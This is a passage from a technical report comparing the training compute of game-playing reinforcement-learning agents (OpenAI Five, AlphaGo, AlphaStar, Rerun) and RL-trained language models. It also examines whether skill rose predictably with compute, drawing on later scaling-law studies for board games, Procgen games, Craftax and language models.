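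OpenAI Five trained for 180 times as long as AlphaGo, rather than 25 times, if the comparison covers only reinforcement learning, and about six times as long if it covers all of AlphaGo's training. Including all of the training also changes the batch size ratio, because AlphaGo's imitation stage used batches of 16 positions and its value network was trained on batches of 32.

OpenAI Five's batches were 480 to 1,440 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's, which held 2,048 positions. But OpenAI Five's model was only about 3.4 times as large, and it trained for only 4.5 times as long.

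Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI Five used about 175 times as much compute as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, and about 35 times as much as the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Multiplying OpenAI's three ratios together gives a factor of 25,000 to 75,000, which is misleading because most of AlphaGo's training did not use the large batch, and because days of training are not a count of gradient steps.

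Model size is also misleading. AlphaGo's policy network had only about 3.9 million weights, but it applied nearly all of them at each of the board's 361 points, so learning from one position took about 8.4 billion operations. Rerun's network was much larger, but its reported compute works out to slightly less, at 7.4 billion operations per timestep for all five heroes combined.

### Choosing a fair comparison

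Learning compute is the right measure for comparing how much work the optimizers did, but a poor measure of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work, particularly for a system that searches. AlphaZero is an extreme case. Epoch AI lists 5,064 processors for it, 5,000 to generate games and 64 to train the network. The listed 1.1 × 10^20 operations, spread over all of these processors for the 34 hours of Go training, would come to only 0.18 teraflop/s per processor, about a thirtieth of the average for Rerun's GPUs. The compute entry evidently leaves out self-play, although the hardware entry includes it.

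When agents train as a population, as in AlphaStar's league, the total should include the experience of every agent that the final result depended on. The Capture the Flag agents learned by playing with and against one another, so the total for that result is about 130 years of experience rather than the four years of a single agent.

Running the simulator takes a larger share of the computation for video games than for board games. Updating a Go board takes a trivial amount of computation compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 network evaluations per move. The CPUs that ran Dota 2 accounted for about 30% of OpenAI's cost, but even the total of 1,030 petaflop/s-days excludes their work. Leaving out the simulator therefore understates the cost of OpenAI Five relative to AlphaGo Zero.

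These different kinds of work can be added up in dollars, although the available estimates are loose. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the computing power needed to replicate AlphaGo Zero's experiments would cost around $35 million. That is almost eleven times The Register's estimate of $3.24 million for AlphaStar's accelerators. The gap in cost is much wider than the gap in the number of operations, and it depends on what each writer assumed about hardware and cloud prices.

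The compute needed to learn a game depends on the training method, so these totals don't measure what each game inherently requires. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo, a Go program that also learns from self-play with tree search, reached the level of a strong professional, or perhaps slightly above, in a week on several dozen GPUs. He estimates that it needed about a fifth of the self-play computation that Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, used to reach that level. For moderate to strong amateur play, KataGo needed 30 to 100 times less computation.

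36 processors running at the average speed of Rerun's GPUs would perform about 1.3 petaflop/s-days in a week. This is about 1/2,000 of AlphaGo Zero's 2,700, but AlphaGo Zero became a far stronger player, so the ratio does not measure the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI lists only 0.27 for KataGo, which suggests that this entry also omits most of the self-play.

### Game agents after 2019

In Epoch AI's records up to the end of 2023, the largest later game agents used less compute than OpenAI Five. Student of Games, a 2021 DeepMind program that plays both chess-like games and poker, used about 430 petaflop/s-days, or 56% of OpenAI Five's learning compute. GOAT, which DeepMind trained the same year on many kinds of tasks in a simulated 3D world, used about 280, or 36%. Student of Games uses search, so its figure may not include all of its self-play.

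DreamerV3 (2023) used even less compute, about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, or one three-hundredth of OpenAI Five's total. It learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model, which reduces the need for real play. Its tasks were different, so its total can't be used to estimate how much compute Dota 2 would take with the same method.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and other fields. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. Writing answers corresponds to playing Dota 2 games in OpenAI Five's training.

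DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually detailed hardware figures for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Training R1-Zero, a first version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. DeepSeek trained both on Nvidia H800 GPUs, which can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format that Epoch AI assumes for its estimates.

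For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of only 5 to 20%, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Utilization is lower because much of the work consists of generating answers. The total for R1 is therefore

142,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 operations

or about 290 to 1,170 petaflop/s-days. The GPU-hours cover both generating answers and learning from them, so the figure to compare is OpenAI Five's 1,030. R1 used between 0.3 and 1.1 times as much. Leaving out R1-Zero, as a count of the final run alone would do, would reduce R1's total by about 70%.

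Comparing R1 with AlphaStar by peak capacity avoids having to assume a utilization. At top speed, R1's GPUs could have performed about 5,900 petaflop/s-days in those hours, and AlphaStar's TPUs about 7,100 in 44 days. The two projects therefore had similar accelerator capacity, but R1 came more than five years later, and its newer chips supplied that capacity in less than a tenth of the chip-hours.

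DeepSeek's later models used more compute. For V3.2, released in December 2025, the company reported using over 10% as much compute for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, as for pre-training. Pre-training the original V3 took about 2.66 million GPU-hours. If pre-training V3.2 took at least as many, its post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours. At the same utilization, that is at least 550 to 2,200 petaflop/s-days, or 0.5 to 2 times OpenAI Five's total.

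Much larger runs exist, but it is harder to establish how much of their compute went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations in total, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. At the launch, xAI indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning would account for about half the total, or 2.9 million petaflop/s-days, which is about 2,800 times the compute OpenAI Five used for learning and acting combined.

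| System | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Relative to OpenAI Five | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.5 | 0.003 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GOAT | 280 | 0.4 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Student of Games | 430 | 0.6 | How much self-play the estimate includes |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 290 to 1,170 | 0.3 to 1.1 | Utilization |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, post-training | at least 550 to 2,200 | at least 0.5 to 2 | Utilization and the size of pre-training |
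| Grok 4, reinforcement learning | about 2.9 million | about 2,800 | Total compute and the share for reinforcement learning |

The ratios for the game agents use OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days, and those for the language models use 1,030. Grok 4's ratio is by far the least certain, because both its estimated total compute and the share used for reinforcement learning could be wrong by a large factor. But even if reinforcement learning took only 1% of the estimated total, it would have used more than 50 times as much compute as OpenAI Five.

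## Did skill rise predictably with compute in these projects?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both became much stronger with more compute, but the published results don't show that anyone could have predicted by how much. Neither team published a formula relating skill to compute or a forecast of how well a larger run would play. When OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent a second time, it produced a stronger agent with about a fifth of the compute.

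"Skill rose predictably with compute" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- More compute gave more skill. Showing this takes agents that differ only in how much compute they used, or one agent that trained under constant conditions.
- Skill followed a smooth curve. This takes ratings at many levels of compute, all on one scale and under the same conditions, and an estimate of how much ratings vary by chance.
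- The curve predicted a larger run. Someone has to fit the curve to smaller runs, state the skill expected from a larger one, and only then train it.

### OpenAI Five's learning curve

Matches against people don't measure how skill rose with compute, because the opponents kept changing. In June 2018, after 11 petaflop/s-days of training by OpenAI's estimate, OpenAI Five won all four of its games against teams from OpenAI and from the audience. In August, after about 100 petaflop/s-days, it lost both its games at The International because its opponents were much better.

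Berner and colleagues plotted OpenAI Five's TrueSkill rating against the compute it had used. The rating climbs to 200 early in training but gains only another 54 points by the match against OG. They suspect that the TrueSkill scale explains much of the early rise, since it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently than good ones.

The curve follows a single run through many surgeries and game updates, but all the ratings come from games played under the final rules. This lowers the early part of the curve relative to the end.

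Berner and colleagues believe the mismatch contributes to the bend near 600 petaflop/s-days, where OpenAI updated the game and gave the network control of buyback (paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately). From then on, the agent trained on a version of the game much closer to the one used for the ratings, so its rating could have risen faster even if it was learning no faster than before.

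OpenAI's way of working probably also made the curve smoother than the training was. When the team found a plateau, it changed the training settings, keeping the changes that worked and reversing the others. It introduced new actions gradually, and if the rating fell, it went back and tried again more slowly. When OpenAI gave the agent control of buyback all at once, the agent misused it, adapted its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes, and became significantly weaker. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably have recovered, but perhaps only by repeating a large amount of training. Skill can therefore fall for a while as compute increases, and a curve drawn from the attempts that OpenAI kept will tend to hide these drops.

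OpenAI Five was improving little by the end of training, and Berner and colleagues say it leveled off at a lower skill than the agent they later trained from scratch. So OpenAI Five's skill curve supports the claim that skill rose with compute, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

### Eight times the compute

OpenAI attributed the victory over OG to using eight times as much compute as at The International. According to OpenAI, the winning version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost there. TrueSkill models win rates with a normal distribution, so this can be converted into rating points:

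P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / 9.9)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 9.9 follows from an 80% win rate at a gap of 8.3 points. A 99.9% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 30 points. Eight times the compute is three doublings, so the agent gained roughly 10 points per doubling.

That figure is imprecise because a small change in a very high win rate changes the gap a lot. At a 99.5% win rate, the gap would be 25 points. OpenAI also warned that the comparison favored the newer version, which had trained under the rules used for these games.

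More than compute changed between the two versions. OpenAI doubled the network's memory layer three days after The International, then added support for more heroes and several new items and observations. The larger network also accounts for part of the eightfold increase in compute. The agent's total experience grew from 10,000 to 45,000 years, a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from doing more arithmetic for each year of play, mainly because the network was larger. Nobody tested how much skill the smaller network would have gained if it had been trained for longer with the same compute.

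The older version may not have been representative of what 100 petaflop/s-days could achieve, either. In the last days before The International, the team thought its agent was probably not yet as good as the best humans, and it repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a surprising improvement. Berner and colleagues list this among the project's "bloopers" and conclude that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings.

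### Rerun as an experiment

OpenAI trained Rerun to measure how much time and compute surgery had saved, but the result also bears on whether compute determines skill.

Compute alone did not determine skill in these projects. Rerun used a total of 150 petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI Five had passed around September 2018, soon after its defeats at The International. Yet Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

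*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) counts this as a fivefold gain in efficiency over two months. It puts Rerun alongside cases such as AlphaZero, which it estimates reached AlphaGo Zero's level about a year later with an eighth of the compute. But it adds that OpenAI Five needed some of its extra compute because the game was changing, though how much is hard to determine.

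Rerun benefited from what was learned in the longer run. It also typically used smaller batches than OpenAI Five, which saves compute but makes training take longer. Rerun trained on the final version of the game from the first day, while OpenAI Five switched to it only in April 2019, so the 98% win rate partly reflects familiarity with the rules.

However, OpenAI stopped Rerun early, once it had matched OpenAI Five. Its rating was still rising, and several settings had not reached their planned final values. The 150 petaflop/s-days it used are therefore not a lower limit on the compute needed to play at this level.

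Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, retraining from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. At 150 petaflop/s-days each, those runs would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Training an agent of this strength could therefore have taken 150, 770 or about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, depending on how much the developers knew at the start and how they handled changes.

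### A test of a simple law

The simplest smooth law would be log-linear, meaning that every doubling of compute adds the same number of rating points:

TrueSkill = a + b × log₂(compute)

Rerun is the best test in the two projects of whether skill rose predictably with compute. Its network and batch size never changed, so its compute was proportional to the number of iterations. Berner and colleagues give its rating at four points, each when OpenAI began to change a training setting. The compute figures and gains per doubling in the table are calculated from their numbers.

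| Iteration | Petaflop/s-days | TrueSkill | Gain per doubling since the previous point | Setting changed from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 40 | 210 | | Team spirit, from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 23,000 | 62 | 232 | 36 | Horizon, from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 43,000 | 115 | 245 | 14 | Entropy bonus, from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 54,000 | 145 | 258 | 40 | Learning rate, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The gain per doubling of compute falls by more than half and then almost triples, whereas under a log-linear law it would be constant. Chance variation between identical runs is only about two rating points, which is too little to explain the difference.

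The same four points fall close to a straight line, but that is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted the ratings. The best line through all four rises by 24 points per doubling, misses no point by more than five, and accounts for 96% of the variation in the ratings. Lines through only the earlier points predict the later ones badly. A line through the first two points gives a rating of 264 at iteration 43,000, which is 19 too high. An agent with that rating would have beaten the real one in about 97% of games. A line through the second and third points gives 250 at iteration 54,000, which is eight too low.

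The changes in settings are a likely reason for the kinks. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its actions partly random, so that the agent keeps trying new things. Cutting the bonus to a tenth makes play less random, which could raise the rating quickly without much further training. The horizon determines how far ahead the agent counts future rewards. In a separate test, OpenAI continued training an agent that had a 180-second horizon, using several longer horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the benefit shrank toward the end of that range.

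Because of these changes, separate runs of different sizes would also have given different results from points along one run. At iteration 23,000, Rerun still had the high learning rate and entropy bonus of mid-training. If OpenAI had planned to end the run there, it would have lowered both beforehand, and the agent would probably have finished above 232. To measure how skill depends on the compute budget, OpenAI would have had to train several agents, each with a schedule suited to the length of its run.

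Rerun won 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which implies a lead of about 20 rating points. But its last listed rating, 258, is only four points above the 254 of the version that beat OG, and a four-point lead would give a win rate of about 66%. The cut in the learning rate may have improved Rerun considerably in its last 2,000 iterations. Or the ratings may be unreliable at the top, because the strongest of the 83 reference agents available to test Rerun was rated only 254.

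### Repeatability and the order of training

The best evidence for predictability in the Dota 2 project comes from its small runs. Four identical week-long runs varied in skill by two points, which corresponds to a win rate of only about 58%. So with everything else fixed, a given amount of early training produced nearly the same skill each time.

Skill didn't rise predictably in at least one OpenAI Five run. In a test of how the number of heroes affects training, the run with five heroes lagged far behind the others for its first 4,000 versions. Berner and colleagues didn't investigate this in detail, but they attributed it to an instability in that run rather than to the number of heroes.

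Even when a training procedure gives repeatable results, introducing the same elements in a different order may not work. This happened in Rerun with Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by either team. OpenAI had introduced the item to OpenAI Five in November 2018 without trouble. When OpenAI included it from the start in Rerun, the agents began to use it and their ratings fell. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the ratings kept rising.

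Berner and colleagues think the difference comes from team spirit, the setting that controls how much heroes share their rewards. Heroes in OpenAI Five already shared all rewards equally when they first encountered the item. In Rerun, heroes still kept more of their own rewards, and losing such a valuable item to another player may have made those rewards too erratic to learn from. If that is right, two runs with the same network, game and compute could reach different skill levels because one encountered an item earlier than the other.

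Skill could also change without further training. While looking into a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent stronger, with a win rate of about 55% against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same parameters always made it weaker. The parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment, and the team never worked out why setting them to zero helped.

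### AlphaStar's rating over training

AlphaStar improved substantially during league training. Vinyals and colleagues tested its agents on Battle.net after the imitation stage and again after 44 days in the league.

| Race | MMR after imitation | MMR after 44 days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |
| Average | 3,699 | 6,053 | 2,353 |

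With gains this large, the final agents would almost never lose to the ones that had only imitated humans. The league stage clearly worked, but it combined more compute with the league's opponents, new update rules and the continued use of human strategies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compute from the rest.

The three agents also had the same hardware for the same time, but their gains differ by up to 567 points. Terran was the strongest race after imitation, and Protoss was at the end. Some of this difference is chance, since each rating is based on about 30 games and has a standard error of roughly 130 points. The races also play differently, so the same training may suit one better than another.

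In a test midway through league training, after 27 days, the agents ranked within the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days, they ranked within the top 0.15% on average. DeepMind had to stop the midpoint test after 50 of the planned 60 games because the accounts were no longer anonymous, and the ratings were still climbing from their starting values. The midpoint agents were therefore probably better than their ratings, and the gain over the last 17 days was probably smaller than it looks. Only two of the three measurements come after any league training, which is too few to show the shape of the skill curve.

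In DeepMind's more detailed internal ratings, the main agents' Elo rose steadily throughout the 44 days for all three races. A single rating can mislead in StarCraft II because strategies often beat one another in rock-paper-scissors cycles, but these were rare among the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 200 cycles that involved only main agents and around three million that involved at least one exploiter, an agent trained to find weaknesses in others. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so their rising Elo reflects real progress within the league.

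The main exploiters' performance fell over the same period, although each had as much hardware as a main agent. DeepMind regularly reset them to the imitation-trained policy, so they couldn't accumulate skill as the main agents did, and the main agents they were trying to beat kept improving. Their additional compute went into new attempts to find weaknesses in those agents.

AlphaStar's main agents improved smoothly with training time, but DeepMind trained only one full league, so we can't compare leagues trained with different amounts of compute. The smaller experiments aren't comparable with the league because they ran for ten billion steps, about a tenth of what a final agent experienced, and most used one map, one race and no exploiters. They do show how much the method matters at a fixed number of steps. An agent trained without human data reached an Elo of 149, while one that used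 human data in all the ways DeepMind had devised reached 1,540.

### What the teams expected

The earliest claim of a smooth curve in the Dota 2 project was about its one-on-one bot. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) charted the bot's TrueSkill rating over several months and called it "surprisingly linear". But the horizontal axis was time, and the post credits the rise to new features, better algorithms and larger scale together. The chart therefore shows the team's overall progress and doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

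After the match against OG, OpenAI wrote that the team had expected the five-player game to require sophisticated new algorithmic ideas, and that the results of scaling up "exceeded our wildest expectations". This surprise suggests that the team had no reliable way to predict skill from compute. After The International, nearly all of the project's compute was already going into one agent, so the team trained for longer, which was the only way to add more.

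The team did make some narrower predictions from small experiments, with mixed results. They hoped that larger batches would speed up training linearly, but the speedup early in training was smaller than that. Berner and colleagues also tested different numbers of heroes and found that a pool of 80 slowed early training by only about 20% compared with the usual 17. They hypothesized that an agent with the larger pool could reach Rerun's level with about 20% more training time.

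OpenAI's one attempt to expand the hero pool during the main run went worse than expected. Training had slowed very little as the pool grew from 5 to 18 heroes, and OpenAI assumed this would hold for larger pools. It then trained for several weeks with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, OpenAI Five reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG, so it played that match with a pool of 17.

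## What later scaling-law studies found

Later researchers trained many agents with different amounts of compute, a controlled test that the OpenAI Five and AlphaStar projects lacked. They fitted a formula to the results and, in some cases, used it to predict larger runs. Skill rose smoothly with compute in several board and video games, including a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and on mathematics problems given to language models. In the most thorough test on games, the predictions were about 80 Elo points too high at 100 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit the formula. But no agent in the game studies used more than about a thousandth of OpenAI Five's compute.

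Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) that a developer planning a large run wants to know how good the agent will be, how to divide the compute between a larger network and more experience, and which training settings to use. Most earlier studies of reinforcement learning addressed only some of these questions and did not check their predictions on larger runs.

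### Board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He rated 2,800 snapshots of the agents in roughly 700 million matches. Training took only about 500 GPU-hours in total. Each run on the largest board was limited to 10^17 operations, or about 0.001 petaflop/s-days.

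For each amount of compute, Jones took the best agent that anyone could train with it. The ratings of these agents are flat at first, when play is no better than random, then rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play. On the rising part, the fitted formula is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

Here C is the number of operations, n is the width of the board, and perfect play has a rating of 0. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 500 Elo points on a board of any size. Adding a row and a column to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and recovering them takes about seven times as much compute (10^(430/510)).

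Jones fitted the formula to small boards and used it to predict results on larger ones. The prediction error shrank rapidly as he added more small boards to the fit. Runs on the larger boards also used far more compute, so this partly tested whether the formula extrapolates to more compute. Jones had wondered whether skill would jump when an agent discovered a key idea, but he found no such jumps. He cautions that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

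Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five tokens on a board with rotating quadrants. They expressed skill as a playing strength γ, which determines the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B),  with Elo = 400 × log₁₀(γ)

If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law. In both games, strength grew as C^0.55, where C is compute, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until the agents approached perfect play. Neumann and Gros trained each configuration six times, and the exponent hardly changed when they used average results instead of the best ones.

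They did not hold back larger runs to test this law, but they checked that their results were consistent with one another. When compute was plentiful, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88. Dividing 0.55 by 0.88 implies that the best network size for a compute budget C grows as about C^0.62, and the best agents in their experiments closely matched this prediction.

In a third game, Oware, strength grew only as C^0.37, and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones, even though a larger network can represent every strategy a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros suspect that the way the program encoded the board made training unstable. In a toy problem where larger networks also did worse, they fixed this by letting a new network generate games only after it had beaten the current one. A smooth scaling law therefore depends on a training method that keeps working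 as the network grows.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counts the Hex, Connect Four and Pentago results among the earliest power laws in reinforcement learning. When the laws are converted to the same form, Jones's law for Hex has an exponent of about 1.3, compared with 0.55 for the other two games. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but suggest that it might come from differences between the games or from Jones's decision to make his networks deeper as well as wider.

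### Intrinsic performance and one-on-one Dota 2

Many reinforcement-learning tasks have no opponents, so they have no natural Elo rating, and the average score can rise very unevenly. In Starpilot, a simple shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Scoring the first five or ten points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

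Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by using compute itself as the measure of skill. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the smallest amount of compute with which any network in the same family, large or small, reaches the same average score. If the cheapest way to score 15 takes 10^16 operations, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^16. Their formula is

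I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps of experience. The other symbols are constants, which depend on the task and the training method. A small network limits performance through the first term, and a lack of experience limits it through the second.

Compute is roughly proportional to N × E, so on a fixed budget a larger network gets less experience. Replacing E with C/N and finding the value of N that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

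best N ∝ C^(1 / (1 + α_N/α_E))

The researchers tested this on a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a toy task with handwritten digits and three games from the Procgen collection, including Starpilot. For Dota 2 they used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and networks whose LSTM had between 8 and 4,096 units. The largest LSTM was the same size as the one in the final OpenAI Five. The agents trained on 13.6 to 82.6 billion steps of fresh play, using each step only once.

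In Dota 2, the best network size grew as C^0.76, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best network would be 5.8 times larger and would train on 1.7 times as much experience. A version of the fit that assumes a maximum possible TrueSkill rating gives almost the same result, with exponents of 0.183 for network size (α_N) and 0.569 for experience (α_E).

This exponent is too uncertain to plan a run like OpenAI Five. The formula covers networks of up to 2.1 million parameters, which are the best choice for budgets of about 0.035 petaflop/s-days. Larger networks had not trained long enough to be the best choice at any budget in the data. Rerun used about 200 petaflop/s-days for learning and acting, 5,700 times as much. Extending the formula that far gives an ideal network of 1.5 billion parameters, eleven times the 134 million in Rerun's LSTM. An exponent of 0.5 from the same starting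 point gives about 160 million, close to the LSTM's size. Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give an exponent of about 0.5 in every field, but call their own results inconclusive on this.

Hilton and colleagues also found that TrueSkill ratings rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, except among the strongest agents. They think this may be because their family of networks has a maximum attainable rating. But two formulas that included such a maximum put it at 35 and 54 on the study's TrueSkill scale, so the data did not determine its value. They trained each Dota 2 network only once and compared compute budgets using snapshots from a single run, which has the same drawback as reading a scaling law from Rerun's learning curve.

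Developers can use intrinsic performance to choose a network size, but not to predict how good a larger agent will be. Ten times the compute gives ten times the intrinsic performance by definition, so that increase can't be used to predict how many games the agent will win.

To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much experience in Dota 2 as in the digit task. Hilton and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how far ahead an agent has to look. They varied how many steps of future reward the agent took into account in the digit task, where each action affected only the immediate reward. The experience needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the number of steps, because later rewards added noise to the gradient.

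### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, designed their 2026 study to test predictions. They used A2C, an older relative of PPO, to train agents on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. In Craftax, the agent fights and explores its way through a series of levels. The researchers did separate runs for each compute budget, with a learning-rate schedule specific to that budget.

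The researchers tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on networks of four sizes, with compute budgets between 10^14 and 10^17 operations. The best batch size grew with compute C as C^0.39 in Starpilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, so ten times the compute called for batches about 2.5 and 1.8 times as large, respectively. This fits the evidence that the critical batch size rises as an agent improves. The best learning rate hardly changed. The researchers also used formulas based on budgets of up to 10^16 operations to choose settings for 10^17. Those settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best combinations.

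The researchers then varied the network size at each budget and rated the finished agents. Because these are single-player games, the agents never met. Zheng and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,024 levels and treated each level as a contest that the agent with the higher score won. They converted the resulting win rates into Elo ratings, with a random agent at 0. The formulas for the best agent at each budget are

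Starpilot: Elo = 241 × log₁₀(C) − 3,186
Craftax: Elo = 224 × log₁₀(C) − 1,987

They fitted these to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 operations and compared the fits with agents trained on 10^18 and 10^19 operations.

| Operations | Starpilot, predicted | Starpilot, measured | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

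At 10^18 operations, one prediction was slightly too high and the other slightly too low. At 10^19, both were about 80 points too high. The predictions were still useful, since an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one on only about 61% of levels. The Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, though it trained on 34 times as much experience.

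The shared shortfall could mean that the line had begun to bend, or that the recommended settings no longer suited runs of that size. Zheng and colleagues trained only one network size at 10^19 operations, so the results do not show whether another size would have closed the gap.

The same method failed when the researchers used the average score instead of Elo. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller runs. An average score depends on how many points the designers attached to each achievement, which may not reflect how hard the achievement is to learn. Elo depends only on which agent did better on each level, so doubling all scores above 20, for example, would change the average but not the win rates used to calculate Elo.

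An Elo rating, however, does not measure what an agent can do. A rating of 2,186 in Craftax does not show which levels the agent can reach, and it depends on which other agents it was compared with. Zheng and colleagues note that this makes Elo less useful where the reward itself matters.

The exponents also depend on more than the game. Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size in Starpilot grew as C^0.44, while Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.65 and 0.54 for the game's easy and hard modes. Both teams enlarged their networks by widening them, but they used different training algorithms and chose their settings differently.

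Both studies concern methods that train a policy directly. *Compute-optimal scaling for value-based deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2026) covers methods that instead learn the value of each action, as DQN does. According to Zheng and colleagues, that work focuses on dividing compute and choosing training settings, so it does not fill the gap in predicting skill.

### What ten times the compute buys

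The Elo laws give a direct answer to how much better an agent becomes with more compute. In Starpilot, ten times the compute adds 241 points. These studies use the ordinary chess formula, with 10 where AlphaStar's has e, so the better-trained agent should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−241/400)) ≈ 0.80

or 80% of contests. The starting point does not matter as long as both agents are on the straight part of the line. The table does the same calculation for the other games.

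| Game | Elo for ten times the compute | Win rate with 2 times | With 8 times | With 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 71% | 93% | 95% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% | 76% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 76% | 78% |
| Oware | 148 | 56% | 68% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues measured lower results for their largest runs. Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, agents with the recommended network size gained 210 points in Starpilot (equivalent to a 77% win rate) and only 123 in Craftax (67%).

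Jones found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He compares this to a simple contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. He suggests that compute might work by giving an agent a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but calls the match serendipity on the evidence he has. The later studies do not support two-thirds as a general rule, since doubling compute gave win rates of only 56 to 60% in the other games.

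### When a larger network did worse

The Craftax results also include an exception to the smooth trend. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. If the best size always grew with compute, the smaller network would not have overtaken the larger one as compute increased.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this results from a rule of the game. On most levels, the agent has to defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level, the door is already open but hard to reach. Agents learned to fight first because it was the easier way to earn rewards, then largely stopped fighting once they discovered how to get through the door. Replacing one skill with another did not require a larger network, and a smaller network could train on more experience with the same compute. The success rates for the two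 skills support this explanation.

This resembles ray interference, a known problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. It arises from the combination of a particular game and training method, so a different algorithm might not have it. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues argue that no single scaling law will hold for arbitrary environments. Their formula still predicted larger Craftax runs fairly well, but they left the 10^14 budget out of the Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate. Someone with only the runs near that budget could have drawn the wrong conclusion about network size.

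### Language models and performance ceilings

For language models, researchers usually measure the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. A straight line would eventually pass that limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore used an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

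R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for the team's final training method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

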